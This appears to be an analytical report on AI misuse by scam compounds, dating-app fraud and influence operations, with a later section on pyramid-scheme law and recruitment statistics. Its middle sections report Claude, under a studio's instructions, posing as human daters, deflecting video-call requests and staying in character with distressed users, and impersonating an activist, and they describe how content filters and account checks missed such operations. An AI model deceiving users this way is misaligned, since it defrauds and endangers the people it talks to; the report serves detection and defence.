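The Poipet network ran four kinds of scam at once. Some users carried on long romances under false identities, and some of these users later recommended investments in cryptocurrency or gold. Others offered fake bonuses from gambling sites, or posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes. All four scams fit the same three stages, with affection or fear replacing enthusiasm in the zing. Users also produced forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations.

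Some users also did office work, which suggested that the four groups of scammers were connected, though this might not have been clear from any single account. They wrote social media adverts for "chatter" jobs in Poipet, promising flights, accommodation, meals, visas and work permits. They kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments. They also translated discussions of expired visas and of rewards for bringing in new staff, and some conversations included references to apparent detention and attempts to escape.

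Records like these, unlike a translated love message, show that there is an employer that is hiring and controls its staff through debt. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports that three widely used content filters, including OpenAI's own, caught none of the romance-scam dialogues the researchers gave them, in which each message was friendly and harmless by itself.

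The same study explains why most of a scam company's accounts would pass such a filter. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of trafficking, and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of the staff made first contact or built trust. Once a target seemed ready to invest, these workers had to hand the conversation to a senior colleague, who took the money. If Poipet divided its labour the same way, the accounts used to write pings and zings would belong mostly to people at the bottom, and those used to write stings and keep records mostly to people nearer the top.

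Other cases suggest that scam operations often expose themselves through office paperwork. A centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation called "Date Bait", in which supervisors tracked the performance of a "Lead Generation" department and a "Reception Team". One user in the network gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The operation's daily reports listed each victim, the staff assigned to them, and a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to take in the end. One such report connects more people than many separate chats would.

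Still, many honest employers, including some farms and building firms, house their workers, lend them money and deduct the repayments from their wages. A search for payroll text alone would mostly find these employers. The signal is strong when the same group of accounts also writes to strangers under false names, and OpenAI already had reason to suspect the Poipet accounts when it read their records. The method also depends on managers being careless enough to put the debts into an AI tool, because an AI company can't see debts kept in an ordinary spreadsheet.

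Even with this unusually full view, OpenAI could not measure the damage. The scammers' messages suggested that they had dealt with hundreds of targets and mentioned individual losses of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify either. It did not publish how many accounts it banned or how many people worked in the operation.

Much of this evidence would disappear if scam companies replaced their chat workers with software. Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers exchange messages for a week with a human and with an AI model posing as one. The volunteers complied with 46% of the model's requests and 18% of the human's. The trial was small, but "Date Bait" had already used a chatbot for initial contact, running on a developer account with OpenAI. A fully automated operation would have fewer workers to trap and fewer debts to record, but its traffic would pass through a few busy accounts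 that would be easier to monitor, like CreatorCore's.

### Whether a ban reaches the organiser

At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, by estimates that the UN human rights office (OHCHR) considers credible. OHCHR's *A Wicked Problem* (2026) concludes that most of them were deceived about the work or the conditions. The office interviewed 19 survivors and reviewed statements from dozens more. Survivors described locked gates, confiscated passports and shifts of 16 hours or longer. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to a harsher compound. None of the 19 received the full wage they were promised.

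OpenAI said it could not determine the circumstances of any individual in the Poipet network. A ChatGPT account would rarely reveal them, because workers in different circumstances would type much the same things. The UN evidence includes a man in hiding from Myanmar's authorities who took a job after learning that it involved scams, because he had no other option. *Characterizing Scam-Driven Human Trafficking Across Chinese Borders and Online Community Responses* (2026), a study of posts on the Chinese platform RedNote, quotes a contracted worker who "earned money from the compound and spent it in the compound". Other workers are petty criminals who came for the money, but some who enter willingly find that they cannot leave.

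Losing the account is a small setback for the organiser. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they registered social media profiles with identities the company had bought, and ChatGPT accounts may well come from the same supply. OpenAI says scam centres usually respond to bans by starting again with a few changes. After WhatsApp closed one operation's investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them.

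The workers are also replaceable. OHCHR says scam centres quickly resume or move after police raids and replace lost workers with new recruits. Some 7,000 people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar within about two weeks in February 2025, but the industry survived. Managers offer the remaining workers up to $2,000 for each person they bring in, about a fifth of what the Thai survivor had to earn in a day. One man learned that he could leave only if he found two people to take his place. A captive, like an LSSC investor, may therefore recruit others to escape a loss.

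Closing a chat account may do little to the organiser, but it could hurt the worker using it, who still has a quota to meet. OHCHR does not report anyone being punished after an account ban, but it describes beatings for missed targets in detail. The ban is still justified because the scam's victims are losing their savings, but other measures are needed too.

The accounts that handle payments, staff and adverts are more useful because they may contain bank details, wallet addresses and managers' names that other companies and investigators can use. Governments have acted against people at the top when they had enough evidence. In October 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on 146 people linked to the Prince Holding Group in Cambodia, and US authorities seized bitcoin worth $14 billion. Cambodia later arrested and deported the businessman Chen Zhi, whom the US had indicted.

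### What a provider owes a worker who may be trapped

Scoop's *Hundreds Of Thousands Trafficked To Work As Online Scammers In SE Asia* quotes the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, as saying in 2023 that coerced scammers "are victims. They are not criminals", and that there are "two sets of victims". International standards tell states not to punish trafficked people for crimes they committed as a result of being trafficked. That rule does not directly bind companies, but Türk's office, OHCHR, also holds that digital platforms must look for and address human rights risks in their business, whether or not the local government does its part. An AI company that has read a list of workers' debts and escape attempts can hardly claim it was unaware of the risk.

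An on-screen message offering help could endanger the worker. Survivors described constant surveillance at their desks. When a Vietnamese woman tried to arrange her sister's escape, the compound's staff beat the sister, shocked her with a taser and locked her up without food for seven days. A provider would do better to pass what it knows discreetly to an anti-trafficking organisation or the police.

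The choice of police force matters because survivors saw officers taking payments from compound managers, and operators often knew about raids in advance. A report sent to the wrong station could lead managers to move or hide the people it was meant to help. Workers who get out may face charges themselves. Of 6,364 people removed from one economic zone in Laos between 2022 and 2024, the authorities formally recognised 25 as victims of trafficking. The debt ledgers and detention messages in a provider's logs could help the others prove what happened to them, but only if the provider keeps the logs after closing the accounts.

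Providers should also be wary of banning people for life. Some compounds forced workers to hand over their bank accounts for money laundering, and experts told OHCHR that banks may permanently shut these workers out. AI companies could do similar damage by sharing workers' names as known scammers. They can instead share the script, the wallet and the manager's phone number, without labeling everyone who typed the messages a scammer.

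The job adverts give a provider a chance to act before anyone is trapped. Blocking or reporting an advert for "chatter" jobs in Poipet could stop someone from travelling there, but honest overseas employers also offer flights and visas, so the provider would need to check who was hiring. But nearly three-quarters of the survivors OHCHR surveyed had heard of the job from, or been recruited by, someone they trusted. Sometimes that person was just passing on an advert, as when one Thai woman's partner forwarded her a Facebook post about restaurant work.

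## Two networks Anthropic uncovered in 2026: a dating-app business and a political operation

In September 2026, Anthropic described two networks in the same threat report that covered the ShinyHunters affiliates. One was a Chinese app studio that ran a dating scam, with Claude writing most of the messages. A scam that automates its chats still needs a few people because a doubtful customer may ask for a live video call, so the studio recruited real people to take the calls. The other was a political operation linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, whose members used Claude from accounts with nothing obvious in common.

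In both cases, the accounts gave a misleading impression of how the operation was organized. Although the studio had recruits, the accounts Anthropic banned looked like those of one operator, while the political operation's accounts looked as separate as those of independent recruits even though it had staff. Both cases are also unusual. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the examples in its report are notable and novel, not typical. The article also lists seven areas of harm in the report, including campaigns to copy Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

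### Three bots to every real person

Anthropic tracks the studio as GTG-15001. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for people it has seen abusing AI.) The studio built more than 20 dating apps, aimed at users in the United States, and advertised them as fully human. In fact, Claude was behind about three-quarters of the profiles that a user swiped through. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, with about 2.36 million messages between them. On average, that is roughly:

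2,360,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 94 messages per user, or nearly seven a day

2,360,000 ÷ 4,700 ≈ 500 messages per persona, or 36 a day

A keen dating-app user could send 36 messages a day, so a single persona's output would not look strange. Together, the personas averaged about two messages a second, day and night.

The studio earned more when these conversations ran longer, because messages and matches used up an allowance that users refilled by buying in-app coins.

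Claude kept the conversations going. In its standing instructions, the studio told Claude never to admit that it was automated, to put off requests for photos or video calls, and to take each relationship through a fixed series of stages. Other companies' models did smaller jobs, such as making profile pictures and scoring faces for attractiveness. The studio's own software invented likes and profile visitors, played recorded video when no real person was available, and tracked users who had begun to suspect a bot.

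The recruits joined by invitation, and their profiles appeared in the same feed as the bots. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reports that the studio hired them mainly for video calls, which the software could not make, and that they also followed users back on social media. When a user wrote to one of them, a small AI model offered three possible replies and the worker tapped one. The tap overrode any automatic reply from Claude, which suggests that Claude could also answer in a real worker's name. The studio paid per message, call and follow-back, and workers could withdraw their earnings once they reached a low minimum.

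Anthropic does not say how many workers there were. If the three-to-one ratio in the feed held across all profiles, 4,700 personas would imply about 1,570 real people. The workers must have known the studio was paying them to chat, but they may not have known how many of the other profiles were bots. Their calls were probably the most persuasive part of the fraud, because a user who had seen one real face had a reason to trust the other profiles.

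These recruits worked inside the studio's web app, where another company's model suggested their replies. They did not need Claude accounts, so Anthropic could not have warned or banned them individually. The other AI company would have seen requests from the studio, not from each worker. As with CreatorCore, the organiser was the only business with a full list of the people involved.

### Why the chats looked like ordinary role-play

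According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible within any exchange. The instructions told Claude to hide that it was automated, but a companion app may also tell a model to stay in character. Users of a companion app know they are talking to software, whereas the studio's advertising, which Claude did not see, promised its users real people.

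The harm was sometimes easier to see than the fraud. In a small number of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users revealed a serious illness or acute distress. Claude recognised the potential harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A monitor that read this reasoning could have raised an alarm at that point, but the alarm would have revealed only that one vulnerable person was talking to a fictional character, not that thousands of others had unknowingly paid to do the same.

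The missing fact was public. Once Anthropic knew which apps were involved, it could compare their advertising with the instructions the studio gave Claude. A provider that sees a customer running thousands of romantic personas can ask which app they appear in and whether the app tells its users about them. This is much like asking an image vendor how it checks consent, and the provider doesn't have to judge 2.36 million messages to do it.

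Anthropic banned a fleet of throwaway customer organisations and the accounts that the studio's employees held directly. Most of the accounts were connected to networks that resell access to Claude, which Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch. Those checks can remove an account without revealing what it was for, so it still takes an investigation to discover that the accounts served the same dating apps.

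The investigation also mattered because no single AI company could see the whole operation. The company behind the small model saw suggested replies and face ratings, and the image company saw portraits. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies and to Apple and Google, whose stores carried the apps.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), points out that Anthropic did not name the studio, say how much money users lost, or mention any complaints to the police. Without loss figures, the harm is hard to compare with that of the Cambodian scams. A user who spent a few dollars on coins lost much less than one who sent savings to a fake investment, but nobody has published figures for either group in these cases.

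### The romance bot that sold help to scammers

Anthropic likens the studio to a case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a Telegram bot that offered several AI models to people running romance scams. The bot advertised Claude as a "high EQ model", meaning one that wrote with emotional intelligence, and used other models to improve profile pictures. It had more than 10,000 users a month and offered several languages for reaching targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. One user asked it to compliment a potential victim, a request that an honest dater could also make.

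The bot's users were more customers than recruits, because its owner sold them a tool and they found their own victims. The dating studio, by contrast, owned the apps, collected payments from the apps' users and paid its workers by the task. Still, the bot's owner, like the founders of AI ModelForge, profited by equipping many strangers to do the same harmful thing.

The published figures do not show whether the dating studio operated on a much larger scale than the bot, as Anthropic says it did. The studio's 25,000 people were targets, while the bot's 10,000 monthly users were mostly people looking for targets. If each of those users had written to three people, they would have reached 30,000, but many may have tried the bot only once, so the true number could be much lower.

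In both cases, a large group of people reached Claude through a service. A provider that cuts off the service cuts off everyone using it, at least from that provider's models. But the bot's users could have picked another model from its menu. Klein, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the study of 832 banned accounts, describes a similar problem in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He says some surveillance operations moved to open-source models when Anthropic's restrictions became too troublesome.

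An independent researcher told Anthropic about the bot, and a tip from OpenAI later led Anthropic to a political operation in Kenya. The bot had to advertise to attract scammers, so an outsider could find it without seeing Claude's logs. The dating studio invited its workers privately, so outsiders could find less evidence of its recruiting, but its apps were sold publicly.

### A political operation with no accounts in common

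The second network, GTG-84006, targeted Iranians at home and abroad. Anthropic linked it to the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an exiled group now based in Albania that wants regime change in Iran, and to the MEK's political front, the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI).

Its members had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. Members also gathered material from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They used nearly 52,000 archived messages to write psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. Other work was closer to ordinary political publicity, such as videos promoting a ten-point plan by the NCRI's president, Maryam Rajavi,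 but the operation hid the fact that the "average Iranians" presenting the plan were AI-generated. Anthropic says the operation also tried to recruit inside Iran, but does not say how many people joined.

The accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, so a search for common cards or devices would have found little. But their members worked in the same way, using a shared agent platform called Viktor, which lets an AI model keep working on a task without a person directing each session. Each workspace had memory files, notes that the model reads again in later sessions. Members filled these with banned words, approved sources and rules for managing social media accounts. One member loaded the MEK's founding doctrine as "strategic base data" for others to reuse, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

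The files and conversations also described an organisation in which a committee approved content and drafts went from correctors to managers. Members repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to the MEK's leadership. Anthropic identified at least four of them as people who worked for official NCRI media outlets.

The reused files and the playbook connect the accounts to one another, and the four employees connect them to the NCRI, but none of this shows who gave the orders. Anthropic considers it likely that tasks were assigned centrally, based on the committee and the notes about the leadership, but it could not verify the extent of central control. A few employees might instead have devised the set-up and shared it with colleagues, although a formal approval committee makes that less likely. Anthropic does not say how many accounts it banned, so the four employees could be most of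 the group or a small part of it.

It also does not say whether the group built Viktor or rented it. If unrelated customers also use the platform, having a workspace on it proves very little, and the reused files become the important link. Most users would have memory files, but far fewer would have a file of MEK doctrine that somebody had prepared for colleagues.

The case has drawn at least one objection from the MEK's side of Iranian politics. Aslani (2026) argues in *Responsible Statecraft’s selective attack on Iran’s opposition conceals Tehran’s AI operations* that a magazine article about the MEK's use of AI drew attention away from what Iran's government does. That complaint would be harder to make against Anthropic, whose report also describes three propaganda operations aligned with the Iranian state.

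### What Facebook saw in 2021

An earlier network linked to the MEK was much easier to recognise. Facebook's *March 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) records the removal of 128 Facebook accounts, 146 Instagram accounts, 41 pages and 21 groups that operators in Albania had used to reach Iranians and others. The Record's *Facebook takes down troll farm linked to Iranian opposition group* (2021) reports that the operators gave themselves away by running several hundred accounts from one place on shared technical infrastructure and by keeping a regular schedule. They posted seven days a week, generally between 6am and 7pm local time, with a pause around midday that Ben Nimmo, who led Facebook's investigations of influence operations, attributed to lunch.

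The network had three separate clusters of activity, according to Tirana Times' *Facebook Removes 300 Accounts tied to Iranian exile group MEK in Albania* (2021). Common infrastructure helped Facebook identify the clusters as one network, and their shared working day suggested a staffed office.

Much of this evidence could disappear when an AI agent does the work. If the agent produces content without a person directing each session, its activity doesn't pause for lunch. Members can also work from different places, because the files give them all the same instructions. But the agent needs those instructions in writing. Facebook's investigators had no such documents in 2021 and found it difficult to say how many people were behind the accounts. Anthropic could read about the committee and identify some of the staff, mainly because members, like the managers in Poipet, had put so much of their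 office life into the AI tool.

### Twenty-nine accounts and one person

Investigators can link accounts by a shared working method and still not know how many people are using them. In another case in the report, GTG-54006, Anthropic found 29 Claude accounts producing fake news in Bengali. The stories promoted the Awami League, the Bangladeshi party that lost power after an uprising in 2024, and attacked its opponents. One person in Gaibandha District was rotating through all 29 accounts, though an investigator might reasonably have suspected a team of party activists.

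This person wrote a program that prompted Claude to produce 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions per batch. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, about 100 batches in total, or three or four per account. The output was meant for livestreams to rural supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

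Mistaking this person for a movement could have led investigators to look for an organiser who did not exist, and readers to blame a political party for one person's project. The opposite mistake was possible in the MEK case. If Anthropic had treated all those accounts as one user's, it would have held someone who only edited news responsible for a colleague's impersonation of an activist.

Signs of work passing between people help distinguish the two situations. The Bangladeshi program kept making the same request, while in the MEK workspaces some people corrected drafts and others approved them. One person could fake these roles, but would have little reason to do so in private working files.

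Counting accounts can also mislead because a team or a set of unrelated people may be using a single account. In 2019 The Intercept reported that a team of four MEK members ran a Twitter persona that had more than 80,000 followers and had published articles in Forbes and The Hill, according to The Record. Another account in Anthropic's report belonged to a reseller and carried traffic from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

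### Content, infrastructure and working method as links

In both main cases, content was the weakest evidence of misuse. The dating personas' messages resembled those of many companion apps. The MEK members more distinctively changed the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", but a sincere supporter with no connection to the operation could also do this. The accounts that Facebook removed in 2021 criticised Iran's government and supported the MEK, according to Associated Press' *Facebook removes hundreds of fake accounts linked to Iranian exile group* (2021), but any supporter's posts would do the same.

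Even a shared doctrine doesn't prove that accounts belong to a single operation. The three Iranian state-aligned accounts in Anthropic's report all invoked the same official doctrine of propaganda as a religious duty, but Anthropic traced them to three different institutions. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes two sets of fake accounts that had posted the same images of the Philippine president, an overlap OpenAI considered insufficient to prove a connection. OpenAI had better evidence linking the campaign to another group of accounts, because these reposted the campaign's material, quoted the same stranger's post within hours and had all appeared in late 2025.

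Content can also make one operation look like several. A French advertising agency used a single Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites. The sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying, so sorting them by opinion would have separated them. Anthropic connected them through their shared hosting set-up. Exact wording is more useful than opinion. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched text from Claude word for word, which is good evidence of where one user's work ended up.

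Infrastructure gives firmer evidence, as it did for the websites behind the fake American newsrooms. For the dating studio, Anthropic could list web domains, a server that carried the operation's traffic, and the apps' backend. But the reseller's account shows that shared infrastructure can also link people who have never met. And the MEK accounts shared no account infrastructure, so an investigator who required it as proof of a connection would have concluded that they were unrelated.

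A shared working method can stay the same even when everything about the accounts changes. Anthropic expects the Bangladeshi operator to come back with new accounts, and has built detection around the way this person works. The dating studio's fixed conversational stages could likewise help identify its next accounts, whatever names were on them. Changing a method is harder for an organiser than changing an email address, because the software, the instructions and the staff's habits all depend on the method.

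However, people can arrive at the same method independently. Two Iranian surveillance units used Claude to fix the same problems in a state case-management system, and Anthropic found that they shared neither code nor personnel. They resembled each other because they both had to use that system. Honest organisations also have much of what the MEK members had, including style guides, lists of approved sources and editors who sign off drafts, so a search for those things would find newspapers and marketing departments. Such a search could help show which accounts belong together, but a ban has to be justified by what the people did, such as impersonating an activist or compiling files on private citizens.

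Anthropic mentions that one of the influence actors was building a course to teach the workflow to others, but does not say which actor or whether anyone had enrolled. The remark appears in a passage about operations that store their instructions in shared files and custom software, so that the people producing the content need not coordinate or even know one another. A course would make the problem worse by extending this way of working to people outside the operation.

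Suppose only the 30 accounts in one operation use a distinctive set of files, so a search for the files finds those 30. If a course then gives the files to 570 students who each open an account, the same search finds 600 accounts, and only 5% of them belong to the original operation. Many of the students may be running harmful campaigns too, but for different clients and under nobody's orders. An investigator would need evidence other than the course materials to separate the operation from the students, such as a manager who approves the drafts or an employer who pays for them.

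## What research on pyramid schemes shows about recruits and organisers

Payments have been central to US law on pyramid schemes since the 1970s, because members of lawful and fraudulent sales networks often do the same things. Lawsuits and public financial records have let researchers see who joined these schemes, when, and what each person gained or lost. Nobody has published records this complete for a recruitment network that uses AI.

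### A legal test based on payments

In multi-level marketing (MLM), people sell a company's products and earn commission on their own sales and on the sales of people they recruit. MLM is legal in the United States. A pyramid scheme can have the same products, ranks and commissions, but its payouts depend mainly on recruiting new members. When newcomers run out, the last people to join lose their money.

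The main US test for a pyramid scheme comes from the FTC's 1975 decision against Koscot Interplanetary, a cosmetics company. Under this test, participants pay for the right to sell a product and for the right to earn recruiting rewards that are unrelated to sales of the product to its "ultimate users", according to Mondaq's *The Positive Implications Of FTC v. BurnLounge For Direct Sellers*. Koscot's promises described 400,000 beauty advisers each earning over $8,000 a year in commission, which would have required $8.6 billion in retail sales. All companies together sold only $5.1 billion of such products, as Hudson, Dickey and colleagues (2024) note in *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements*, an FTC staff report.

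In 1979 the FTC decided that Amway, which sold household products, was not a pyramid scheme. Amway required distributors to sell 70% of what they bought to customers or other distributors. Truth in Advertising's *The Enduring Primacy of Retail Sales in an MLM Context* explains that anything a distributor used at home had to come out of the remaining 30%. A rule like this makes it harder for members to buy stock they don't want just to qualify for bonuses. The FTC still ordered Amway to stop fixing prices and misrepresenting what distributors could earn (*In the Matter of Amway Corporation, Inc., et al*, 1979). False earnings claims are illegal whatever the structure of the business, and the FTC has cited them in its recent cases against AI business schemes.

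BurnLounge, an online music seller, was a harder case because it had a real product. Judge Christen (2014) explains in *Federal Trade Commission v. BurnLounge, Inc.* that anyone could join as an "Independent Retailer" and earn points to spend on music or other merchandise, while those who paid extra became "Moguls" and could earn cash. One cash bonus depended solely on selling premium packages to new recruits, even if nobody bought any merchandise. The appeals court ruled that BurnLounge was a pyramid scheme. According to the FTC, the test for a pyramid scheme doesn't require rewards to be "completely" unrelated to product sales.

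The court relied on an analysis of BurnLounge's own data by Peter Vander Nat, an expert witness for the FTC. According to Expert Institute's *9th Circuit Affirms Admission of Economics Expert Witness*, the data showed that the chance of cash rewards attracted Moguls much more than the merchandise in their packages did. Watching one Mogul would not have shown this, because a member of either a pyramid scheme or a lawful network might sell an album to a friend and sign up a cousin. The two differ in where the commission money comes from, which an investigator can find out only by adding up payments across the company.

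There is still dispute over how to weigh income from sales against income from recruitment. Many MLM companies believed they were safe if sales to end users brought in more money than recruitment did. Social Selling News' *FTC Staff Challenges Status Quo on Pyramid Scheme, Income Disclosure Guidelines* reports that FTC staff rejected that simple "primary source" test in a March 2024 letter to the industry's trade association. The FTC's *Business Guidance Concerning Multi-Level Marketing* lists broader evidence, including what behaviour the pay plan encourages, why people sign up, and who buys the products and why.

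Direct Selling News (2025) objects that this definition is subjective and departs from Koscot. The objection is reasonable because a company can calculate its share of retail revenue but can't be sure how a regulator will judge its incentives. But a scheme can easily manipulate a fixed share by making recruits buy products every month and recording the purchases as sales.

### Why half the recruits find nobody

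In 1977, the statistician Joseph Gastwirth published a model that shows why most members of a pyramid scheme cannot recruit, although promoters often say that anyone who works hard can. He and P. K. Bhattacharya explained in *Two Probability Models of Pyramid or Chain Letter Schemes* (1984) that they had developed such models for lawyers prosecuting promoters.

In the simplest version, people join one at a time, and each newcomer joins through an existing member picked at random. Suppose the scheme ends with n members, and consider the person who joined in position k. The next newcomer chooses among k members, so the chance of choosing somebody else is (k − 1)/k. The newcomer after that chooses among k + 1 members and misses this person with probability k/(k + 1), and so on. Member k recruits nobody only if every later newcomer chooses somebody else:

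(k − 1)/k × k/(k + 1) × … × (n − 2)/(n − 1) = (k − 1)/(n − 1)

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves the simple fraction on the right. To find how many recruits member k can expect, add up the chances of being chosen each time:

1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln(n/k)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The share of members who recruit nobody is the average of (k − 1)/(n − 1) over all positions k from 1 to n. The numerator takes each whole number from 0 to n − 1 once, so the average is exactly one half.

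Many schemes also pay commission on the recruits' recruits, and on everyone below them. When member 10 joins, that person is a tenth of the membership. Each newcomer then lands somewhere below member 10 with a probability equal to that branch's current share, so on average the share stays at a tenth. In a scheme that grows to 1,000 people, member 10 can expect a branch of 100, or 99 people below. The results for four members of such a scheme are:

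| Position in a scheme of 1,000 | Chance of recruiting nobody | Expected recruits | Expected people below, at all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9% | 4.7 | 99 |
| 100 | 9.9% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7 | 1 |
| 900 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Member 10 has about seven times as many direct recruits as member 500, but 99 times as many people below them. Paying commission on every level therefore concentrates the money much more than paying only for direct recruits.

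Working harder can change which members of a pyramid scheme recover their fee, but not how many do. A scheme of 1,000 people contains 999 recruits, because everyone except the founder was recruited by another member. If members need three recruits each to recover their fee, at most a third of them can do so. The share is much smaller when recruiting is random. Smythe, in *Pyramid schemes*, gives Gastwirth's result that about 1 in 2^r members of a large scheme recruits at least r people, so about one in eight recruits three or more.

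Smythe also describes a scheme from a Connecticut court case, in which people bought dealerships in a "Golden Book of Values". In a version with 270 places, the 135th person to join had about a 15% chance of finding two or more recruits and a 3% chance of finding three. Limiting how many people each member can recruit spreads recruits more evenly, but even in a chain letter where each buyer may sell only two copies, about 38% of buyers sell none.

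The model's weakest assumption is that all members are equally likely to make the next recruit. In practice, some members are more persuasive than others, and many give up after a week. Both differences should make the results more unequal than the model predicts.

### What recruits gained and lost

Bosley and McKeage (2015), in *Multilevel Marketing Diffusion and the Risk of Pyramid Scheme Activity*, compared such a model with unusually complete records of recruitment into Fortune Hi-Tech Marketing, a US company whose recruits typically paid $299 to join and could then sell satellite television, skin care and other products. A settlement with Montana had given the state's officials the joining date, location, fees and commissions of all 3,737 people recruited there between 2006 and March 2010. Six states and the FTC took action against the company, which closed permanently under a later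 settlement, in 2014, without admitting wrongdoing.

About 94% of the Montana recruits lost money. On average, they paid a $299 fee and earned $39 in commission, for a loss of $260. Four people took 48% of all the gains, and the most successful made about $240,000. The true losses were larger, because the records leave out travel, product purchases and most other expenses.

Recruits had little reason to concentrate on selling. Selling a satellite television package earned them 80 cents, and recruitment rewards exceeded product commissions by at least 25 to 1. Vander Nat, who also gave evidence in this case, calculated that at least 88% of the company's payments to participants ultimately depended on recruitment.

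Earlier recruits did better on average, as the random model predicts:

| Joined | Recruits | Average gain or loss | Made no profit | Stayed more than a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2006 to May 2007 | 92 | +$3,989 | 86% | 22% |
| June 2007 to May 2008 | 499 | +$497 | 92% | 9% |
| June 2008 to May 2009 | 734 | +$154 | 90% | 6% |
| June 2009 to March 2010 | 2,413 | −$180 | 96% | Not known |

The comparison is a little unfair to the last group, who had less than ten months to earn anything before Montana stepped in. Still, joining early did not help most people. Even in the first group, 86% made no profit, and a few very successful recruiters accounted for the high average. But the top earner joined in August 2007, more than a year after the records begin, and someone who joined in June 2009 had made about $54,000 by the following March. An investigator who assumed that the earliest members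 were the most important would have overlooked both.

Multiplying each group's average in the table by its size shows that Montana's recruits, taken together, were about $290,000 ahead on the recorded fees and commissions. A pyramid scheme can't make its members richer as a group, so the extra money must have come from recruits in other states or from purchases that the records omit. Anyone who saw only this part of the accounts could have mistaken the network for a profitable business.

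A study of Forsage avoids this problem because it covers every payment in the scheme. Forsage ran as a smart contract, a program that receives and forwards payments automatically, on the Ethereum blockchain, where every payment is public. In *Forsage*, Kell, Yousaf and colleagues (2021) used the records from the scheme's launch in January 2020 to mid-January 2021 to calculate the profit or loss of each of the 1.04 million addresses that took part. New users paid at least 0.05 ether, Ethereum's currency. The program passed the money straight to earlier users, following the referral codes that linked each person to a recruiter.

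About 88% of the addresses lost money, a total of 305,785 ether, or roughly $96 million at the average value of the ether that users sent. The winning addresses made 265,619 ether, and transaction fees account for most of the difference between the losses and the gains. The top 1,000 addresses, about 0.1%, received half of the profits. The owner's address had the largest profit, partly because the program placed anyone who joined without a referral code directly beneath it. One person can have several addresses, so probably fewer people than addresses lost money.

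Just under 12% of addresses made a profit, close to the one-in-eight chance that Gastwirth's result gives for finding three recruits. The match may be partly luck, because only one of Forsage's two payment systems required three recruits to recover the price of a place. The other required six, and the model gives only a 1.6% chance of finding that many. Users could also buy up to 12 places in each system, each costing twice as much as the one before. Only about 1% of transactions included the kind of payment that could reach a user who had not recruited anyone, although popular promotional videos falsely claimed that people could earn thousands of dollars without recruiting.

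Lawful MLM companies also pay most participants very little. Hudson and colleagues checked the websites of more than 600 MLMs and analysed the 70 income statements with usable figures that they found in February 2023. From 27 of these, they could work out the share of participants the company had paid nothing, and in 17 of those it was more than half. They could estimate the share receiving $1,000 or less a year for 33 companies, and at 32 of them it was over half.

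The companies did not make this easy to see. One reported that its average active seller received $1,434 a year, and mentioned in smaller print that the average for everyone was $834. If inactive sellers received nothing, then:

834 ÷ 1,434 ≈ 58% were active, so about 42% received nothing

None of the 70 statements deducted all of the participants' expenses, and some left out what people earned by reselling products, so the figures don't show how many people ended up worse off. The figures may not be typical of MLMs either, since most MLMs publish no statement.

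The industry has another explanation for the low payments. Its trade association counts 7.9 million of the 14.6 million US participants in 2022 as people who joined only to buy products at a discount. Hudson and colleagues point out that the association doesn't explain why these people signed up as sellers when they could have registered as "preferred customers". Many probably did want a discount, but some may have hoped to earn money and given up. Low and unequal incomes can't prove that a company is a pyramid scheme, so investigators also need to know where the money came from.

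### How quickly recruits come and go

Bosley and McKeage overstate turnover among the Montana recruits when they infer, from the 3% who paid a renewal fee, that 97% left within a year. About two-thirds of the recruits had joined less than a year before the records end, so most had not yet had to decide whether to renew. Among those who joined before June 2009, only about 8% stayed for more than a year. The company's national renewal rate was even lower, falling from 5.8% to 2.4% between 2009 and 2012.

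The scheme grew quickly in spite of these departures. Revenue from joining fees in Montana rose by about 33% a quarter, while the fastest-growing of ten publicly traded MLM companies managed 8%. Recruitment was also stronger in counties where unemployment had risen most. To find out how people came to join, Bosley and McKeage used a standard model of how new products spread:

new recruits in a month = people still available × (p + q × share who have already joined)

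The number p represents people who join without another member's influence, perhaps after seeing an advert, and q represents people who follow others. In and around Billings, Montana, recruits joined in two waves, and q was 0.28 in the first and 0.48 in the second. The researchers could not distinguish p from zero in either wave, and they conclude that people joined through personal contact. That is likely, since the company had little direct contact with potential recruits, but a few years of monthly figures from one city can't rule out some effect from adverts.

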